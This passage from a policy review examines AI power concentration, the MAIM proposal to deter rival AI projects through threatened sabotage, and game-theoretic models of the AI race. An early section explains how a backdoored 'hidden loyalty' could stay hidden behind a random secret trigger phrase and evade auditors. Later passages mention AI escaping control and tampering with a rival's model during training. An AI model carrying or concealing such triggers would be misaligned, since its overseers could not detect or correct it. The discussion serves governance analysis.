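Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their most capable systems with several institutions, so that no single group has exclusive use of them. They also want governments to buy AI for important systems from more than one company, so that if one developer's AI had hidden loyalties, it would not control everything. In Project Glasswing, a developer shared a restricted model with many organisations, but chose them to fix software. Legislatures, courts and independent auditors would also need access to act as a check on a president or a chief executive. The American early-access programme lets executive branch agencies see what companies have. That makes a coup by a company harder, but it could make one by a president easier if nobody else in government has the same access.

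Another proposal would require developers to disclose what their best internal model can do, how much compute it is using and who can run it without safeguards. Anthropic partly did this for Mythos Preview by publishing a 244-page description, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* calls the company's first for a model it was not selling. But Anthropic published it voluntarily, which a company planning to abuse a model would not do.

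Independent evaluators could make concealment harder. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would place them inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators of this kind. They would be most useful against concentrated power if they could see how executives use internal models and the company could not dismiss them for objecting.

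Developers could also apply safeguards to their own leaders. They could train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, whoever gave the instruction, and keep records of all internal use. Anyone who can retrain the model could remove the refusal, so developers would have to require several people to approve any such change.

Audits for hidden loyalties are the hardest of these remedies to carry out. An auditor can test how a model behaves, but a well-designed loyalty might appear only after a secret phrase. If the phrase is six words chosen at random from a list of 2,000, there are about 64 billion billion possibilities, too many to try. Auditors would have to look inside the model for signs of the loyalty, which is still unreliable, or check the data and code used to train it. To check the data and code, they would need complete records, including records of any earlier model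 that wrote the code or produced the data.

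## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A company may let independent evaluators examine its internal models, but it is unlikely to let a rival country's government do so. A state that fears another country's AI project therefore has to restrain it some other way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed that the state could threaten to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

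They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating counterattack.

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is not. If the United States keeps control of it, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over China. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including China. Either way, China has a reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no state can safely bid for dominance, because its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

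The paper predicts that states will want to sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone advises. It therefore recommends that governments agree on rules that make the sabotage predictable and, ideally, unnecessary.

### From spying to air strikes

A state would begin by spying on the rival project. If it found something alarming, it could secretly interfere with training runs, then openly hack data centres or their power supplies, and as a last resort physically destroy them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney adds killing researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would disable electronics across much of the United States. Delaney thinks these steps are far less likely than hacking. Starting with small attacks would give the rival a chance to slow down or negotiate before any physical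 attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes several ways to keep the arrangement stable. States would tell each other which kinds of AI work they would sabotage and how far they would go, and would keep discussing this as the technology changed. The channel for talks on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in May 2026 might be a place for these discussions. States would also let others verify what their data centres were doing, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that sabotage became impossible. According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM should also want data centres to be far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

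Leaving AI projects open to sabotage seems to conflict with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. The two are compatible up to a point, since security that stops a criminal gang may not stop China's intelligence services. But Delaney points out that for MAIM to work, a government would have to do without the highest of the five security levels. The United States would then have to accept that China could probably steal its best model.

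### What rivals can see

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that AI projects give signals as clear as those nuclear deterrence relies on. Satellites and radar detect a missile launch within minutes and show where it came from, and every government knows what it means. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the building might be used to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI. Even a spy who obtained the model might misjudge what it could do in a war.

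Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspections are harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that have few other uses. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. A state might refuse for fear of what else the inspectors would learn.

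*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) objects to MAIM mainly because states cannot see each other's AI progress clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may misread each other's progress, but reply that this would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack early out of fear. They also expect governments to learn a good deal about rival projects, because states routinely spy on foreign technology and most AI companies have very lax security.

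The reply is right that the danger would exist without MAIM. But a government that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects has staked its reputation on doing so, which gives it an extra reason to act on doubtful intelligence. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

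Experts disagree about whether a slower race would help. Sarah Kreps suggests that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. For MAIM, openness would be more useful than speed, because speed would leave rivals less time to interpret what they see of each other's projects.

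### No obvious moment to act

A nuclear power knows that the act it must deter is a missile launch. The nearest equivalent in MAIM is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves rather than only assisting people.

A company might cross the line so gradually that nobody noticed, even though the distinction is clear in principle. Its engineers could review every change an AI makes one year, half of them the next, and hardly any the year after. Computing power can also grow gradually. A country that adds 10% a month has almost ten times as much after two years, though no single month's increase looks like a reason for war. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to cutting thin slices from a salami.

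Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested the limit by taking down the US power grid. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never do so.

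Those examples are easier cases, because vague threats work best when the target loses little by obeying them. Russia gives up little by keeping its aircraft well away from NATO's airspace, whereas a country that stays well away from automated research gives up profits, scientific progress and possibly its position in the race.

MAIM is most relevant to takeoffs of intermediate length. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If the explosive part lasts three months, as in Bostrom's example, a rival would have to detect it, decide what to do and attack within that time. A much slower takeoff may give nobody a DSA, in which case nobody needs to attack.

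In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven. AI might be superhuman at programming for years before it was much help in biology or political strategy, and new inventions would still need testing and manufacturing. No single advance would then give a country control of the world. If Mazarr is right, a state would find it hard to decide when to sabotage a rival's project and would have less reason to do so.

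### How much an attack has to destroy

Sabotaging an AI project is less certain to work than nuclear retaliation, which is almost certain to be devastating if even a few weapons survive. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or hide it underground. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

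Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the biggest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Protecting the data centres and supply chains would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on AI.

An attack on an AI project can also succeed without destroying everything, because a long delay may be enough. A disarming nuclear strike, by contrast, fails if one submarine survives. If a project had equal amounts of compute at 20 sites and lost 15 of them, a training run that would have taken six months would take two years on the remaining five. Mazarr's hundreds of targets are therefore less of an obstacle if a few sites hold most of the compute, but the objection still holds if a country can train its best models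 across hundreds of small sites.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity may not be enough to stop a rival's AI project. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could shut down an AI that had escaped control. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. A foreign attacker would not have to obey American law, which is one of the obstacles the paper identifies, but it would still have to deal with backup generators.

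The attack also has to come early enough. Bombing a data centre during training can ruin months of work, but once training is finished, the developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also use it to block the attack. The RAND critics think this would let the fastest state veto the whole arrangement.

Less violent methods might work as well. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with an American model during training, or claim to have done so. If American officials could not rule out tampering, they might not trust the model with weapons or military plans, and a superintelligence that a government won't use gives it no DSA. In the discussion of Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending MAIM described stealing a model as arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

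### What a racing state has to lose

Even if sabotage were certain to work, the threat of it might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state loses its AI project whether it stops the project voluntarily or its rivals destroy it. The state may as well race and hope that the attack fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from nuclear deterrence. Suppose a state gets 0 for restraint and 10 for achieving dominance. If it would lose 2 in ruined equipment when sabotaged, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 83%. If a nuclear first strike would also bring 10, but retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, even a 1% chance of retaliation makes the strike not worthwhile. Unlike MAD, MAIM therefore works only if there is very little doubt that the other side would respond.

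Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project instead of improving its AI. It might also choose safer kinds of research if those were less likely to provoke an attack. And if it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, others would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but a state that learns its rival's intentions are hostile still has to decide whether to start a war.

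### Accepting the risk of war

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney see this as a reason to doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same threat to show that vague warnings work. If it has deterred foreign hackers from attacking the American power grid, it may also deter them from attacking American data centres, and the United States could then race without much fear of sabotage.

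An attacker could try to avoid retaliation by hiding its identity. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike MAD, doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent whoever is responsible. But they also want small attacks to serve as warnings, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning. The victim can't tell whose limits it has crossed or whom to negotiate with, and may not even realise that the damage was deliberate.

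Threatening to sabotage the attacker's own AI in return might not help the leader either. Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares such an exchange to chess, where a losing player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. China might accept losing the second-best AI project if the United States lost the best one. Russia, with little advanced AI to lose, would have even less to fear.

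Several critics also note that governments regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of seeking total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But people accepted it only after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments may not see a comparable demonstration of superintelligence in time.

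### A one in four chance

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

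Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM stops the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The same figures also imply a risk that Delaney does not calculate. There is a 42% chance that China carries out a serious attack, and a 40% chance that the United States then does not back down, which gives a 17% chance of a confrontation in which the United States continues after an attack on its AI projects. Not every such confrontation would become a major war, since the United States might only move its research underground. But there would be about two of these confrontations for every three cases in which MAIM works as intended.

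The estimates are personal judgements, and the claims affect each other. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to fight, they may not attack. If American leaders think they would have to back down, they may never start racing openly, and MAIM would have worked without any sabotage.

The 70% for the first claim depends partly on whether nuclear weapons would still protect China from a superintelligent opponent, and partly on what Chinese leaders believe. Delaney says that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, found that Chinese experts did not think China was approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, and that they cared as much about using AI widely as about having the best model. A Chinese government that shared these views would have no reason to sabotage a rival's AI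 project.

Delaney therefore says that supporters of MAIM might want to make China more worried about a race to superintelligence. This could backfire badly, because a government convinced that superintelligence confers a DSA might try to deter its rival but might also try to build superintelligence first. A Lowy Institute article argues that a winner-takes-all prize would push states to launch unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other side could launch its own.

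### Attacking because of a belief

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position if it fights later, and a pre-emptive war because it thinks the enemy is about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, though, sabotaging a project that might produce a dangerous weapon in a year or two is preventive. The difference matters in law because pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

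A state that believes a rival will soon gain a DSA has an unusually strong motive for preventive war, because it could not catch up later. Mueller emphasises that leaders act on their expectations about AGI, which matter more than the true state of the technology. A state could therefore attack to prevent a DSA that was never possible.

Sensible leaders can make this mistake. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's DSA would do it 100 units of harm, and that sabotage, which is certain to work, would do it 10 units on average because of the risk of war. It should attack whenever it puts the chance of a DSA above 10%. If its estimates are accurate and it attacks at just over 10%, nearly nine out of ten attacks will hit projects that would never have produced a DSA. The more harm a government expects from a rival's DSA, the weaker the evidence it will accept as grounds for an attack.

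In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could build a bomb. The United States did not attack, China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the two countries have not fought a nuclear war. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme.

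An incident in 2026 shows that AI can itself create the false belief. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report from that September. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but it led the military to prepare quickly to intercept the ship by force. The incident had nothing to do with a lead in AI, but checking a report that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself would be harder than boarding a ship to look at its cargo.

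*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make states more or less likely to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack to preserve it than its rivals are to attack to prevent it. One plausible reason is that the leader would have new weapons and limited time to use them, while its rivals would risk war against a stronger enemy. MAIM is mostly about restraining a leader before it succeeds, so it offers little protection once the leader has a monopoly.

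China might also prefer to let the United States develop advanced AI first. Mueller suggests that China could copy American discoveries and use them more effectively, in which case sabotage would only destroy what it hoped to steal. Waiting is most attractive if China expects a short American lead to be harmless, and becomes less so the more it believes that the first country to succeed will gain a DSA.

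### Protecting projects instead of exposing them

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace in the Cold War depended on each side knowing that it could not gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is enforced by striking first. But both rely on states leaving something exposed to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left their cities exposed so that neither would feel safe enough to attack. Both continued to protect their weapons, while MAIM would have states leave the AI projects themselves exposed.

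Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure much harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller similarly recommend making the American AI industry resilient and preparing to counter any new weapons a rival develops. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster however quickly AGI arrives, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

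Resilience also has drawbacks. Mueller notes that a country has to pay for most defences in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the country left unprotected. Hacking can also be so cheap that even a small chance of success makes it worth trying. Moving data centres underground might discourage an attack, or it might convince a rival that the country is preparing for dominance and that only a much larger attack would stop it. The second reaction is more likely if the rival expects a sudden takeoff, whereas Mazarr's strategy assumes a gradual one.

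A promise not to attack would also leave China unsure what the United States would do once it had superintelligence. Delaney considers whether the Americans could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard, but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. To rely on the safeguard, China would also have to verify that it worked and that nobody could remove it, which would probably mean letting Chinese inspectors examine America's most valuable model.

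## Papers arguing that the race defeats its own purpose

Sabotage is a way to stop a state that wants to race. Other papers argue that a well-informed state would not want to race, even if it were purely selfish. Most of them model the race as a simple two-player game, usually between the United States and China.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as the racers do, that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which is close to a DSA over other states. They also assume that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about their own survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing endangers the state that races.

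### How a racer could lose

One danger is war. A state that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has a motive for preventive war, so the premise that justifies the race also gives the other side a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a racer might avoid this, and none of them is much comfort:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and nobody would need to beat it.
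- The racer might hide its project, which would be very hard with data centres of the size required.
- The rival might hold back because it expects to win. In that case the race is close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If spies can get into the project, the rival can catch up by copying the project's work; otherwise, it has to choose between attacking and losing.

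The racer could also lose control of its AI. A system that could overwhelm every foreign army could also overwhelm the army of the state that built it. An advantage this large probably requires AI to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave developers very little time to adapt their methods of control. This point is weaker if one country slowly outgrows the others, as in Davidson's scenario, but Katzke and Futerman think rivals would see such a lead coming and either copy it or intervene.

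Finally, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so winning a race meant to protect liberal democracy could end democracy in the United States.

These arguments work best against people who fully accept the premise that AI will be decisive. A government that wants better AI for its economy and army, but doesn't expect it to be decisive, can ignore them without contradicting itself. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

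### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many racers admit that the race is dangerous but consider it a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think that states are really in a trust dilemma. Each side's best outcome is for both to hold back, but each would rather race than hold back alone. They illustrate this with the following payoffs to one state:

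| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If both states hold back, or both race, neither gains by switching alone. A state's best choice therefore depends on what it thinks its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, so even a state that thought its rival would probably race could sensibly hold back.

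The most questionable payoff is the 2 for building superintelligence while the rival holds back. A state with no competitor could take its time over safety, which would reduce the danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman can still give this outcome a low value because they assume that states want security more than dominance. If a state valued dominance at 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

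### Which payoff breaks the racers' argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at the trust dilemma by starting with payoffs that represent the racers' own view and then changing the payoffs for one outcome at a time. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
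| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Racing alone brings less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual restraint brings more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing increases several risks at once. Solving alignment would remove only some of these, since people could still misuse an obedient AI or start a war over it. Laws and treaties take time, however fast the technology moves. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful when competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result.

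Racing is still the dominant strategy after this change. If the rival holds back, a government gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In this version, convincing a government that a race would be a disaster for both sides is therefore not enough to make it stop.

The next change lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a DSA may require a wide lead and not just crossing a threshold first. Racing and restraint then have the same payoff if the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true of strict dominance. But racing still yields 1 more than restraint if the rival races, so the slightest suspicion that the rival will race is enough to make a state race too.

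The result clearly fails only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. A state that trusts its rival to hold back then gets 5 from restraint and 3 from racing, and restraint is the better choice if the chance of the rival holding back is above one third. They justify the increase by arguing that cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, would reduce the risks that remain when nobody races. Supporters of racing will probably dispute this, because they doubt that such cooperation would work.

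The result can fail even without assuming successful cooperation. If racing alone were worth only 2, mutual restraint at 3 would already be better. Someone could value racing alone that low because they thought a DSA very unlikely, or thought a lone racer might well destroy itself.

Racing would also stop being the dominant strategy if a mutual race were bad enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's DSA. If a mutual race were worth −1, a state facing a rival determined to race would do better to give way and get 0. But if racing alone were still worth 4, this would be a game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way.

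They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in, but they do not say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to. As evidence that the race had not properly begun in 2025, they cite low government investment in frontier AI, researchers who moved freely between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it expected the loser of the race to be dominated.

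### RAND's two-country game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, replace the fixed payoffs with variables. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk of catastrophe.

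Countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x) to a country's chance of winning, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the two countries are in a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone is worth an extra 0.25 × 8 = 2 before counting the cost.

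| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Stays at baseline alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

If the cost c is 1, a country always does better to accelerate, but if c is 3, it does best to match its rival. A decisive strategic advantage would make A much larger. If A were 22, accelerating alone would be worth an extra 5, so a cost of 3 would no longer prevent the prisoner's dilemma.

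A higher c does not make restraint more attractive once the rival has accelerated, because both countries then incur c either way. Accelerating in response gains 2 whether c is 3 or 3,000. But a higher c does reduce the trust that restraint requires. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the example, this threshold is 67% when c is 3 and 10% when c is 20.

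Abraham and colleagues also consider repeated play. In each round there is a probability, p, that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect returns on their existing AI and choose again. If each has to keep the same pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Until AGI arrives, C is the return per round when both countries stay at baseline, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. If careful development earns more, a long wait for AGI makes restraint easier. But faster development may well earn more, since customers want the best model. Suppose F is 0.5 higher than C and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. In the earlier example, restraint would then be stable only if c were above 6.5, instead of above 2.

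Countries can do better if they respond to each other's choices. Under a "grim trigger", both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The example with c at 1 is a prisoner's dilemma when played once. Suppose it is repeated, and the return per round is 1 if both stay at baseline, 0.8 if both accelerate and 1.5 for a country that accelerates alone. Keeping the agreement is then worth more than breaking it if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round (15 against about 13), but slightly less if the chance is 50% (7 against 7.15).

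An agreement could therefore hold while AGI seems distant and collapse as AGI gets close, when the agreement would matter most. The model keeps the chance of AGI arriving fixed, but real governments could see the collapse coming and break the agreement earlier. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

### How the size of the lead affects a moratorium

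The countries in RAND's game are equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a variable for the leader's advantage in capability and examines when each state would choose to pause. In its model, racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence.

The model also includes uncertainty about the technology and the size of the winner's advantage. When that advantage is at its maximum, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. The cost of losing control uses the same scale, so a cost of 2 means that a disaster is worth −2. With the winner's advantage at its maximum and uncertainty at 0.1, the paper's formulas give these ranges for the cost of losing control:

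| Leader's advantage | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When the two developers are level, a joint pause is possible once a disaster is clearly worse than losing, but it depends on trust if the harm from a disaster is 8.9 or less. A lead of 0.2 removes the need for trust, because it is larger than the 0.15 that the follower can gain by racing. The leader can pause and still have a 62% chance of winning. The follower, however, has little chance of winning safely, so it is more willing to gamble. If only the follower races, the chance of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both do.

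A small lead makes a pause harder to get. With a lead of 0.1, the follower joins only if it rates the harm from disaster above 2.8, compared with 1.6 at parity. The racers' usual advice, to get ahead and then slow down, therefore works in this model only if the lead is big enough for the leader to slow down alone, or if the follower is also very afraid of disaster.

A joint pause also becomes easier when winning is less decisive or the race is less predictable. At parity, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the cost at which a pause becomes possible, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has almost the same effect.

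A government's choice depends on how bad it believes a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that this belief is strengthening, and cites open letters from experts, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and a declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. But much of this evidence concerns experts and the public rather than governments, and a country can sign a declaration without giving anything up. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, and that it cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

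### When the race is already under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disputes the idea that a bigger potential disaster makes restraint more attractive. It responds directly to RAND's game, which it treats as modeling a choice made before the race begins. In its own model, the race has begun and the rival is about to deploy AGI.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, the prize is worth 4, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 20 in a disaster. A state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8. If it waits and the rival deploys an equally risky AI, it expects −0.2 × 20 = −4, so it does better by deploying even though it expects a loss. If each side would lose 40 in a disaster, the expected payoffs fall to −5.8 and −8, but the advantage of going first is still 2.2. The paper calls the conditions under which states deploy despite expecting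 a loss the "suicide region".

This result is consistent with the trust dilemma, in which a state should also race if it knows its rival will. But if a state's restraint made the rival more likely to wait, both might avoid the 20% risk.

Sharing the benefits would also help. In the example with a disaster cost of 20, guaranteeing the second state about 44% of them would eliminate the suicide region, because neither side would then rush to deploy an AI that it expected to be harmful overall. That is a large share, and the winner of a DSA could refuse to hand it over.

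### How bad it would be to lose

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a rational state would still build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as losing control, so it prefers the 10% risk.

The answer depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Let Chinese dominance count as a harm of 1 and a loss of control as a harm of k. Going ahead has an expected harm of 0.1k and holding back has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1k + 0.9), so the United States should hold back if k is above 2.25. Many people would consider human extinction far more than 2.25 times as bad as foreign domination. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton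 thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider it unrealistic to treat defeat as equal to catastrophe. But they find that dropping this assumption makes breaking an agreement more tempting when the chance of catastrophe is low. This is likely because a state has less to fear from the race that would follow. Making defeat less frightening therefore weakens the motive to race in self-defence, but it can also make states less afraid to break an agreement.

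### Whether states could check on each other

In a trust dilemma, verification only has to make a state confident enough that its rival is holding back. In the examples above, the required confidence ranges from 10% to 67%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think imperfect inspections could be enough. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and the country's economy would not yet depend on it.

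Aarne and Petrie propose building a secure processor into AI chips that could prove to others how the chips had been used. Inspectors would also take some chips apart to check for tampering. If they examined one chip in every thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips. If a state initially thought there was a 50% chance that its rival had altered such a batch, a clean inspection would make it 73% confident that the rival had not. That is above the threshold in every example here, though a rival could cheat in other ways, such as secretly making chips without the processor.

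Rendall and colleagues doubt that any such arrangement could last forever, because improving algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors can't watch every computer. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge a similar problem if developers can spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Verification may therefore give safety researchers more time without permanently preventing a race.

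### A rival that sees less danger

The best reply in defense of racing is that the other side may estimate the risk differently. The RAND and moratorium models both assume that the two states agree about the dangers, and both papers list this as a limitation. Experts disagree about the dangers. In surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

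The moratorium model can show how much disagreement about risk matters. Suppose two states are level and racing gives each the same boost as before, but one puts the risk of disaster at 15% and the other at 5%. The more worried state would keep to a joint pause if the cost of losing control were above 1.6, while the less worried one would need a cost above 6.8. If both put the cost at 3, the less worried state breaks the pause. The other would keep pausing alone only if the cost were above 8.9, so it races too.

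Inspections would not solve this problem, since they would only confirm that the less worried state was racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets a state see what its rival is doing, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. Severe economic sanctions might make a state pause even if it saw little danger, but they would have to outweigh the value it placed on a DSA.

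When more than two developers compete, the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably far from the frontier, but cheaper training could make them more important.

A state that considers its rival careless can even see a greater danger as a stronger reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this extra motive the "saviour premium":

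Saviour premium = cost of disaster × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

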